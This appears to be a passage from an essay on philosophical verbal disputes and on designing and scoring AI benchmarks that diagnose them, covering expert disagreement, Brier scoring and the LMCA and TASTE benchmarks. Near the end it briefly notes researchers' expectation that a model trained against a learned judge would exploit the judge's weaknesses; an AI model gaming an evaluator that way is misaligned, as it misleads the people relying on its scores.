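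Chalmers's main definition of a verbal dispute requires a disagreement about meaning, so it excludes Amir and Beth's dispute, because Beth privately shares Amir's meaning. But Chalmers also gives a rougher criterion, that the parties would agree about the sentence if they agreed about the word. Amir and Beth meet this criterion, so their dispute counts as verbal. Cohnitz objects that the criterion would also cover two actors quarrelling on stage.

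Pretence complicates any test in which models or hired players argue for assigned positions. The designer should say whether markers are to judge the player or the character.

### Principles that give too much

An account can also classify too many disputes as merely verbal. This happens if a dispute counts as merely verbal whenever the parties take the disputed sentence to make different claims, which seems a natural criterion. Suppose Amir and Beth argue about whether a neighbour is tall. Amir saw her last week and knows that she is about 2 metres tall, while Beth remembers a child of 1.4 metres. Amir calls people tall from 1.80 metres and Beth from 1.81, so "She is tall" makes a slightly different claim for each of them. By this criterion their dispute is merely verbal, even though they disagree about her height by 60 centimetres. Hardly any two people draw the line for "tall" in exactly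 the same place, and the same is true of "expensive", "here" and most other words, so almost every ordinary dispute would be merely verbal.

A looser criterion requires only that what one party asserts is incompatible with what the other says in denying it. If Amir's cut-off is *a* and Beth's is *b*, he asserts that the neighbour is at least *a* tall and she denies that the neighbour is at least *b* tall. These conflict only if *a* is at least as high as *b*. If each of them independently has one of *n* equally likely cut-offs, the chance of this is

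(1 + 2 + … + *n*)/*n*<sup>2</sup> = (*n* + 1)/(2*n*)

With ten possible cut-offs, the chance that two people really disagreed about somebody's height would be 55%, and it would approach 50% as the number of cut-offs grew.

Kocurek's rule, which gives both speakers the same meaning and checks whether they still disagree, handles this case better. Amir thinks the neighbour is a woman of 2 metres, who is tall by either cut-off, and Beth thinks the neighbour is a child of 1.4 metres, who is not tall by either, so the dispute is wholly factual. The rule works because it uses their beliefs about the neighbour's height, not just what the sentence claims.

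*A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* (Rott, 2015) shows that four principles for telling a real disagreement from a merely verbal dispute are each plausible but cannot all be correct. Rott's example is whether Sarai lied in Genesis 12, where she passes as the sister of her husband, Abram. Two readers could know the story equally well but have different concepts of lying. Anyone who turns such principles into instructions for markers will have to give up at least one, and two careful experts might give up different ones.

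### Whether composite objects exist

The best-known disagreement of this kind concerns ontology, the study of what exists. In 1987, Peter van Inwagen asked what one has to do to some objects to make them compose a further object. Sider (2009) recounts in *Ontological Realism* that some philosophers answered "nothing". On their view, the coins in your pocket and the Eiffel Tower already make up a single object. Others said the objects have to be fastened together, and still others hold that no composite objects exist.

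Hirsch argues that disputes like the following are verbal. Suppose a room contains a brown pencil and a pink ball. Some philosophers believe in an object that consists of the pencil at first and the ball later, so they accept the sentence "Something in the room is first brown and later pink." Their opponents reject it, but both sides agree that there is first something brown in the room and later something pink.

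The opponents can therefore take a believer's use of the disputed sentence to mean only this, which makes it true. The believers can likewise suppose that their opponents use "something" for a narrower range of objects, much as "There is no beer" usually means that there is none in the fridge. Each side then speaks the truth in its own community's language. Hirsch concludes that the only question left is what the words mean in plain English, and that common sense settles it in favour of tables and pencils and against the pencil-ball.

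Theodore Sider replies that one possible meaning of "there is" may match the basic structure of the world better than the others, or "carve at the joints", just as "electron" picks out a real kind of particle. If so, and if words tend to have such meanings even when other meanings would make more of what speakers say true, then both sides mean the same thing by "there is", and one side is wrong.

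In *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese* (2014), Sider prefers a second reply, which allows that Hirsch may be right about ordinary English. Philosophers could agree to speak "Ontologese", a language like English except that "there is" has whatever joint-carving meaning is available, and ask in it whether composite objects exist. Hirsch objects that people cannot escape charitable interpretation by announcing that they speak a better language. If someone moved to Israel intending to speak the world's oldest language and then talked just like a Hebrew speaker, we would say they were speaking Hebrew. Sider answers that Ontologese requires only a small change to a language its speakers already know. Physicists do something similar when they ask whether simultaneity has a certain property and agree to ignore what the everyday word implies.

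Sider's replies depend on "there is" having a joint-carving meaning, which he assumes in this paper and defends elsewhere. He doesn't expect to convince Hirsch, and aims only to show that someone who believes in such a meaning can consistently resist Hirsch's argument. Belleri argues in *Ontological Disagreements, Reference, and Charity* that Hirsch's method, which relies on charity, ends up portraying the ontologists very uncharitably. Greg Restall raises a more general obstacle in *Merely Verbal Disputes and Coordinating on Logical Constants* (2015), where he suggests that, in a certain sense, it may be impossible to have a merely verbal dispute over basic logical words such as "not" and "there is".

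Cohnitz describes a possibility that neither "verbal" nor "substantive" fits well. Suppose humans count two apples on a table as two objects, while Martians count three, because they also count the pair as an object. If each side can acquire the other's concept, they can distinguish "human objects" from "Martian objects" and stop arguing. But their concepts of existence might be so basic that neither side could understand the other's. Cohnitz says Chalmers's method would classify this dispute as substantive, although the two sides would be talking past each other. He calls it a deep conceptual disagreement. An answer key with only "verbal", "partly verbal" and "substantive" has no label that fits such a case.

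### Whether the dispute about the dispute is verbal

Hirsch and Sider disagree about whether ontologists are having a verbal dispute. In *Is the Hirsch–Sider Dispute Merely Verbal?* (2010), Marsh argues that Hirsch and Sider's dispute is also verbal by Hirsch's test.

If one community talked like Hirsch and another like Sider, they would mean different things by the best "interpretation" of a language. For Hirsch's community, it would be the one that makes speakers' ordinary statements true. For Sider's, it would be the one that gives their words joint-carving meanings, even if this makes many of their statements false. Hirsch's community would then be right, in its sense of "interpretation", to say that the ontologists' dispute is verbal, and Sider's could also be right, in its own sense, to deny it.

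Marsh then argues that it is more charitable to read the two communities as meaning different things by "interpretation". If they meant the same thing, each would be making a conceptual blunder, like somebody who says that Smith is taller than Jones but that Jones has the greater height.

One could object that new evidence might change Hirsch's or Sider's mind, which would make their dispute substantive, like the one about the ball. Marsh answers that such evidence is no more likely to turn up for their dispute than for the ontologists' dispute they are discussing. If it exists for both, the ontologists' dispute is substantive and Hirsch was wrong about it. If it exists for neither, the objection fails.

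Marsh is inclined to conclude that Hirsch and Sider really do disagree and that Hirsch's test is faulty, though he admits he has no strong argument for this. The alternative is to accept that their dispute is verbal. In *Modeling Metadisputes*, Kocurek shows that this position is at least consistent, and suspects it may be the best one.

His reason is that people's statements may not settle what they mean. Suppose one ontologist says that composite objects exist and another says that they don't. They might mean the same thing by "exist", in which case one of them has a false belief about objects. Or they might have the same beliefs about the world and mean different things by "exist". Either interpretation could explain everything they say. Interpreting them charitably doesn't settle which is right, because ontologists also say that they mean the same thing, and the second interpretation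 makes them wrong about that. If nothing else settles it, there may be no fact about whether their dispute is verbal.

This problem is less serious for everyday disputes such as Amir and Beth's, because we can separate what they mean from what they believe if we have their verdicts on enough other months.

### Three sources of divided labels

Two experts may understand a dispute in the same way and still label it differently because they mean different things by "verbal". In *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, Becker argues that talking past each other and not really disagreeing have an equal claim to the name. Two of Kocurek's examples show how one can occur without the other. If one person says that Hera is "here", meaning in the city, and another denies it, meaning in the house, they are talking past each other. Two astronomers who know all the facts about Pluto, and know that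 they use "planet" differently, are not talking past each other, but they may still argue about how to use the word.

Experts also use "merely verbal" in different ways. Jenkins, Miller and Kocurek use it for disputes that rest on a misunderstanding, while others use it for disputes in which nothing important depends on the word. An examiner can apply the elimination test to the experts by asking them to describe a dispute without the word "verbal", and to say instead whether the speakers agree about everything else, whether they know that they use the word differently, and whether anything important depends on it. If the experts give the same answers but disagree about whether to call the dispute verbal, their own dispute is verbal.

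Experts can also disagree because they interpret the speakers differently. If somebody says "A whale is a big fat fish" but would take it back on learning how whales differ from other fish, Hirsch sees a reason to call her dispute with a biologist substantive. Ishmael, in *Moby-Dick*, knows the differences and still calls whales fish. A marker who has only the sentence must guess which kind of speaker said it, and two markers may guess differently. More information about the speaker should make them more likely to agree.

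That remedy fails when the experts are uncertain about something they couldn't learn from any transcript. Two philosophers might agree on what "verbal" means and on everything the ontologists have said, but be unsure whether one meaning of "there is" fits the world better than the others. They may also differ about how much evidence a diagnosis needs. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that philosophers usually express themselves carefully, so anyone who calls one of their debates merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof. An expert who gives this point great weight will choose "verbal" less often than one who doesn't, even after reading the same texts.

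### What surveys can add

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on 100 questions. As The Point's *Where the Light Is Better* describes, respondents could also reject a question by saying that it was too unclear to answer or that there was no fact of the matter. In its account of the earlier survey, PhilPapers lists these options separately from "agnostic/undecided" and "insufficiently familiar with the issue". These distinctions are useful for labelling disputes, because an item needs improving if an expert finds it unclear, but may not if the expert is undecided.

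But neither answer means that a dispute is verbal. Hirsch thinks disputes about composite objects are verbal, but he also thinks common sense gives the right answer in plain English. He could choose one of the ordinary answers, which would leave him out of a count of philosophers who reject the question. Someone else might say there is no fact of the matter about an ethical question without thinking the two sides mean different things.

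The survey also asks about questions, while a diagnosis of a verbal dispute concerns the particular people having it. *Quantifier Variance and Realism*, a review of Hirsch's collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes a similar point about ontology, saying that it is fairly clear what it means for van Inwagen and Sider to have a merely verbal dispute, but much less clear what it means for "the" dispute between their positions to be verbal.

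Few experiments seem to have tested how people without philosophical training label disputes. They would be easy to run with cases such as the cup, the ball and the pub, in which the reader knows exactly what each speaker believes. If most people gave the same labels as the experts, designers could recruit markers much more widely. If they didn't, researchers could ask the same people to describe each dispute without the word "verbal", to find out whether they had understood the dispute differently or only used the label differently.

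## Scoring diagnoses when the experts are divided

Suppose ten philosophers read the same dispute and seven call it verbal. One model gives a probability of 0.9 that the dispute is verbal, and another gives 0.7. If the answer key follows the majority, both models count as correct and get the same score.

The Brier score separates them. It is the squared difference between a model's probability and the outcome, which here is 1 if a philosopher says "verbal" and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. If the examiner picks one of the ten philosophers at random, the expected scores are:

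- for the model that says 0.9, 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25
- for the model that says 0.7, 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

In general, if a share *s* of the experts say "verbal" and the model says *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*)

The second term depends only on the experts. It is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly, and no model can score below it on average. An examiner can subtract it so that a test with many divided items doesn't make every model look bad. After the subtraction, the model that outputs 0.9 scores 0.04 and the model that outputs 0.7 scores 0.

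A model that answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25, the same as the model that said 0.9, although its answer gives no information about the dispute. On a dispute that all ten philosophers call verbal, it would still score 0.25, while an answer of 0.9 would score 0.01, so a test needs plenty of items on which experts agree. Cooper and colleagues had a similar problem with their expert ratings of arguments. Only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a program that gave every argument the average rating.

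Ten philosophers are also too few to measure *s* well. If they are a random sample of a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would say "verbal" runs from about 40% to 89%. *PluriHarms*, a benchmark of how harmful people judge prompts to be, measures how much they disagree and has 15,000 ratings for 150 prompts, or about 100 per prompt. With that many philosophers per dispute, the interval would shrink to between 60% and 78%. But getting 100 philosophers to read several hundred disputes would be expensive.

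### Predicting a poll

A larger panel doesn't help if its members mean different things by "verbal". Take the version of Amir and Beth's dispute in which they agree about the outage but a refund depends on whether the service was "reliable". All ten philosophers might understand the dispute, yet seven call it verbal because it arises wholly from a difference over meaning, and three don't because they reserve the word for disputes in which nothing important is at stake. A model then gets the best possible score by assigning "verbal" a probability of 0.7, which rewards it for predicting how philosophers use a word. If it analyzes the dispute correctly but can't predict how popular each definition is, it will probably score worse.

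The same split can have other causes. If the transcript leaves it unclear whether Beth thinks the outage lasted 25 minutes or 60, seven philosophers may read her one way and three the other. Then 0.7 is a sensible answer. Or seven philosophers may have called Anna and Ben's dispute about the buses wholly verbal because they overlooked the disagreement about cancellations. The other three are right, but a model that agrees with them and gives 0.1 scores 0.57, far worse than the model that always gives 0.5.

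The Brier score does not distinguish between these three panels. Showing that the experts' average is stable would not help either. In *TasteBench*, a benchmark for predicting how foods taste, individual tasters agreed only slightly more than chance would produce (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.077, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their combined rankings were quite stable, with a reliability of 0.825 when the researchers split the panel in half. A big enough panel of philosophers would also give a stable percentage, but if they were using two definitions, that percentage would reflect their vocabulary.

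### Naming the account

An examiner can avoid polling experts by asking whether a dispute is verbal according to a particular account, such as Kocurek's rule or Miller's definition. Experts who reject Miller's definition can still agree about what it implies. The labels a designer builds into test disputes using Kocurek's rule are also relative to one account.

We can easily check whether a model is using the definition it is given. When Beth argues against her own opinion for practice, her dispute with Amir is merely verbal under Miller's definition but not under Jenkins's. A model that gives the same answer under both is ignoring at least one of them.

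But some accounts take as much judgement to apply as the word "verbal" itself. To apply Hirsch's test, an expert must decide what a community's words would mean on the most charitable interpretation, and two experts who accept the test could decide differently. A model can also apply an account correctly and still give bad advice. Beth's dispute is verbal by Kocurek's rule, so a model that gives her that answer is right, but she may then drop the matter and lose her refund.

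### Asking without the word "verbal"

Another option is to build the answer key from three narrower questions that avoid the word:

1. Do the parties agree about the facts, stated without the disputed word?
2. Would they agree if they gave the word the same meaning?
3. Does anything important depend on how they use the word?

The table lists the answers to these questions for five versions of Amir and Beth's dispute. In every version, Amir uses the uptime meaning and believes there was one 25-minute outage. Only the version with a refund has a contract.

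| Beth's meaning and belief | Agree on the facts? | Agree if they share a meaning? | Anything at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute meaning, 25-minute outage | Yes | Yes, on either meaning | No |
| The same, with a refund for any month that was not "reliable" | Yes | Yes, on either meaning | Yes |
| Ten-minute meaning, 30-minute outage | No | Yes, on either meaning | No |
| Ten-minute meaning, 60-minute outage | No | Only on the ten-minute meaning | No |
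| Uptime meaning, 60-minute outage | No | No, they share one already | No |

These answers contain more information than a label. They distinguish the two disputes that have identical facts. The philosophers on the first panel would have labelled those disputes differently while agreeing about every entry in the table.

These cases also show that the questions need careful wording. When Beth believes the outage lasted 30 minutes, she and Amir disagree about a fact that doesn't affect their argument, so the examiner should ask whether they disagree about any fact *that could change either party's verdict*. When she believes it lasted 60 minutes, the question about a shared meaning has no single answer, so the examiner has to ask it once for each meaning.

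Narrower questions can be ambiguous too. Cooper and colleagues asked raters to score how central the claims attacked by a critique are to a position, and how strongly the critique refutes them. Suppose a critic objects that approval voting fails an extremely important criterion. Approval voting does fail it, but the criterion isn't important. If the target is the claim that approval voting is a good system, the critique is a weak refutation of a central claim. If the target is only the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, the critique completely refutes a claim that hardly matters. Raters had this difficulty so often that Cooper and colleagues stopped trying to resolve disagreements about either score and compared only the product of the two.

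Someone marking a verbal dispute could have the same trouble with the question "Does anything important depend on how they use the word?" One expert may count confusion among students as important, while another counts only money or legal rights. It is safer to ask whether a specific thing, such as Beth's refund, would change.

The narrower questions probably won't bring the experts to agreement about the ontologists' dispute over composite objects. Hirsch would say that the two sides agree about the facts once we set aside "there is", while Sider would say that they still disagree about a fact, namely what exists. But the experts' answers to these questions at least show what they disagree about, which the label doesn't.

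An examiner can measure how much of the experts' division the three questions remove. If ten experts split seven to three on "verbal", the lowest possible expected Brier score is 0.21. If they then answer all three questions unanimously, that minimum falls to zero for each question, and the split was over the word "verbal". If they still split seven to three on whether Amir and Beth agree about the outage, they have read the transcript differently, and the designer should add more evidence of what Beth believes.

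### Scoring the argument for a diagnosis

Experts who can't agree on a diagnosis may still agree on whether an argument about it is any good. Suppose someone claims that Anna and Ben's dispute is just semantics because they set different standards for "reliable". One critique might point out that they also disagree about how often the company cancels buses, and would still disagree about that if Ben adopted Anna's standard. Another might say only that reliability is a complicated concept. A marker doesn't need a theory of verbal disputes to see that the first critique is better.

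The largest collection of expert judgements of this kind is LMCA, short for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It has 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 expert ratings, on topics such as philosophy, decision theory and risks from AI. The version that Cooper and colleagues described in 2025 had 951 arguments. Experts rate each argument from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

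- *centrality*, how much the position depends on the claims under attack
- *strength*, how far the critique refutes those claims
- *correctness*, how much of what it says is true
- *clarity*, how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- *dead weight*, how much of it contributes nothing
- *single issue*, whether it keeps to one point
- *overall* quality.

The product of centrality and strength measures how far a critique refutes the position. If the product is 0.25, someone who had found the position fully convincing should lower their confidence in it by a quarter. The critique about cancellations would score close to 1 on both centrality and strength, because the position fails if Anna and Ben would still disagree when they used the same standard, whichever standard that was.

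The rubric also has a rule for ambiguous positions. The rater should mainly consider the plausible interpretation on which the critique does worst. If a position has two equally plausible readings and the critique refutes only one, the critique gets a very low score. This lets two raters who favour different readings give similar ratings, and it favours critics who notice and answer both readings. But an examiner couldn't tell from a low rating whether a model had noticed the ambiguity, since other failures also lead to low ratings.

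One drawback of scoring arguments is that a good argument can support a wrong diagnosis. The point that Anna and Ben set different standards for "reliable" is true, relevant and clear, but someone who considered nothing else would wrongly conclude that their dispute is wholly verbal. A model might rate each argument accurately and still weigh them badly. An examiner who cares about the diagnosis therefore has to score it too, at least on disputes with planted answers.

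### How discussion changed the ratings

To see how far experts agree, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques, while two others rated 43 and 23 of them. The raters first worked without seeing one another's ratings, then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their differences. They were told to change a rating only for a reason about the critique itself, not just because others disagreed.

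The table gives the distance between ratings and the group's final average, measured as a weighted average of the differences on each dimension. Zero means an exact match.

| | Distance from the final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before the discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after it | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Emery Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper, after rechecking but before the discussion | 0.077 |
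| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. Three remained large. In one, raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about how convincing an imagined case was, and the third was about whether the position had already allowed for the critique's point. Raters agreed closely about the strength of one critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true. This is consistent with arguments being easier to judge than conclusions, but it is a single example.

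Cooper's own figures suggest that the meetings account for only part of the improvement. She cut her distance from the final average by more than a third by rechecking her ratings before she saw anyone else's. She found that looking at the best AI judges' ratings helped little compared with rereading. Many of the early differences came from simple slips, such as misjudging by eye what proportion of a critique's claims were correct.

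Experts labelling verbal disputes should therefore reread and relabel the cases privately before they meet, and the examiner should keep the labels from the first reading, the second reading and the meeting. If the experts converge after rereading, they had missed something the first time. If they converge only in the meeting, they may have explained something to each other, or some may have given in to the more stubborn ones. Jiang and colleagues found that models that talked until they agreed often settled on a wrong answer, and people can do that too.

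### What the ceiling allows for

According to Epoch AI, LMCA's main score is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly. The benchmark's creators estimate that even an ideal judge would reach only about 0.85, or a score of 85, because human ratings are noisy.

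Correlation with the experts' ratings does not reward models for giving every argument a middling rating, but it also hides constant bias. If one model's probability that a dispute is verbal is 0.2 higher than another's on every item, the two have the same correlation with the experts, although the first over-diagnoses verbal disputes far more. A benchmark that used this score would have to report each model's average bias separately.

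The ceiling is also based on a small group's ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so about two-thirds of the ratings are hers. The other experts made most of their ratings independently, and they agree with her much more closely than models did. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld had also rated by 2025, his average distance from her first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. But this group has worked together for a long time. Philosophers from rival schools would probably agree less when rating an argument that a dispute is verbal, which would lower the ceiling for such items.

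No model has reached the ceiling. Cooper and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the best scores on LMCA were still well below 85, and loosely estimated that models would start to get close in about a year. LMCA makes up 60% of their Conceptual Reasoning Index. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the index, so it must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, which is what it would have needed if it got 100 on the other two benchmarks.

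Results from 2025 use a different measure, which checks whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the same order as the human ratings. The penalty is zero for a correctly ordered pair and the difference between the two human ratings for a reversed pair, so reversing an excellent critique and a terrible one adds the largest penalty. Random ratings have an average penalty of 0.173 per pair. GPT-5 did best of the models then available, with 0.080, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090. Letting models reason at length before answering made no consistent difference, which Cooper and colleagues attributed to training that concentrated on mathematics and programming.

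### A judge trained on expert ratings

A model could do well on LMCA without following the arguments, just by recognising who wrote each critique. Most critiques by language models are weak, while the long ones by the researchers are almost always strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides the best evidence on how much this matters.

The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. They then trained the model to move its probabilities towards the expert's rating, and repeated this with five different splits of the data into training and test sets.

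Training improved the ratings in all five. It closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. One test set had 58 model-written critiques that the expert rated 0.1 or lower. The original model rated 29% of them at least 0.9, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it rated none of either kind that high.

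This pattern could mean that the model had merely learned to distrust fluent, confident prose. The researchers therefore rewrote the critiques in other words and tested the model on the rewrites. It kept its advantage over the untrained model, and its ratings of the rewrites were very close to its ratings of the originals. Translating the critiques into Mandarin gave mixed results, with the trained model doing worse than the original in two of the five test sets. Longer training seems to help with this. For one test set, the ranking errors were:

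| | Before training | After 3 passes through the data | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The model that made 12 passes learned from only 262 critiques. If a few hundred ratings are enough to improve a judge this much, a panel of experts could produce a useful training set of arguments about verbal disputes in weeks.

The rewrites show that the gain doesn't depend on exact wording. The researchers acknowledge that they can't show that the model follows the argument, because some superficial clues survive a paraphrase. A vague critique, for example, is still vague when reworded. The researchers also expect that a model trained to score well with such a judge would exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

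Paraphrases are especially difficult to use with verbal disputes, because replacing "free will" with "control" may change what the argument says, and then the rating *ought* to change. Examiners would first need to check that the paraphrases preserve the meaning, and also add rewrites that keep the style but change the point. For instance, they could edit the critique about cancellations to say that Anna and Ben agree about cancellations and disagree about the colour of the buses. A judge that follows the argument should rate the edited version much lower.

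### When experts judge the whole proposal

Experts agree much less when they have to give an overall preference. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick, from two AI safety research proposals, the one that experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the comparisons with high agreement, partly by requiring that researchers had reported strong confidence.

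Researchers who had not helped to set the labels agreed with them 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and the confidence filter together raised that agreement to 68%. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the label on 77% of the 92 pairs in the finished benchmark. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on 60%.

That is clearly below the human figure but not clearly above chance. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The lowest-scoring frontier model in the study scored about 41%, which is within that range, so its score doesn't show that its preferences are the opposite of the experts'.

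One commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used too little computation. The time may matter less than what the experts were asked to do. LMCA's raters also took only 5 to 15 minutes over a short position and critique, but they had a rubric that defined each score and a specific text to compare the critique with. A good research proposal, by contrast, has to be important, feasible and original, and experts can weigh these differently. Judging whether a dispute is verbal is more like the task in *TASTE*, while judging whether a given objection shows that the two sides would still disagree is more like the task in LMCA.

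Filtering a benchmark of verbal disputes for expert agreement would also remove the disputes between ontologists and most of the cases in which people might want a model's help, though it would keep the dispute over William James's squirrel. An examiner could publish the divided items as a separate set and score them with the narrower questions.

### Critiques that turn on a word

Neither benchmark directly tests whether a model can tell that a dispute is verbal. LMCA's rubric has no dimension for it, and none of the examples in Cooper and colleagues' paper requires such a diagnosis, though a few depend on how somebody uses a word.

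The simplest example of a possible verbal dispute is in the rubric itself. The position is that only 10% of people have some property, "which isn't many", and the critique is that 10% is quite a lot. The two sides agree on the percentage, so they may differ only over where "many" begins. Raters should give the critique a low score unless it explains why 10% is a lot in the context.

In another example, the position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". The three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what she believes and makes no moral claim.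 According to another critique, the moral claim is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true, which implies that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9, one of its largest errors on the dataset. It correctly classified the premise as describing a belief, but still treated the word "ought" as introducing a moral claim. The two critiques open with almost the same sentence, so style does little to distinguish them. A judge has to work out how the word is used in each premise, which diagnosing a verbal dispute also requires.

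The closest example to a real verbal dispute is about freedom. The position is that poverty leaves people less able to use their freedom but doesn't make them less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique is that it would be strange to call somebody born without legs free to walk and somebody whose government removed their legs at birth unfree to walk, since both have lived with the same limitation.

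The four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and it is one of the three cases in which a large disagreement remained after the discussion. Cooper and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how compelling each rater found the comparison. But the position and the critique give the same account of what each person can do and who caused it. They may differ only over whether "freedom" describes a person's options or how others have treated them. Or they may differ over more than the word, such as whether the state owes the poor the same remedy that it owes people it has harmed.

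Redwood Research could turn this into a test of diagnosis by adding two more critiques of the same position. One would argue that the dispute is entirely about the word "freedom", and the other that it is about what the state owes to people in poverty. The raters disagreed about the comparison with the legless man, and this test would show whether they also disagree about the new critiques.
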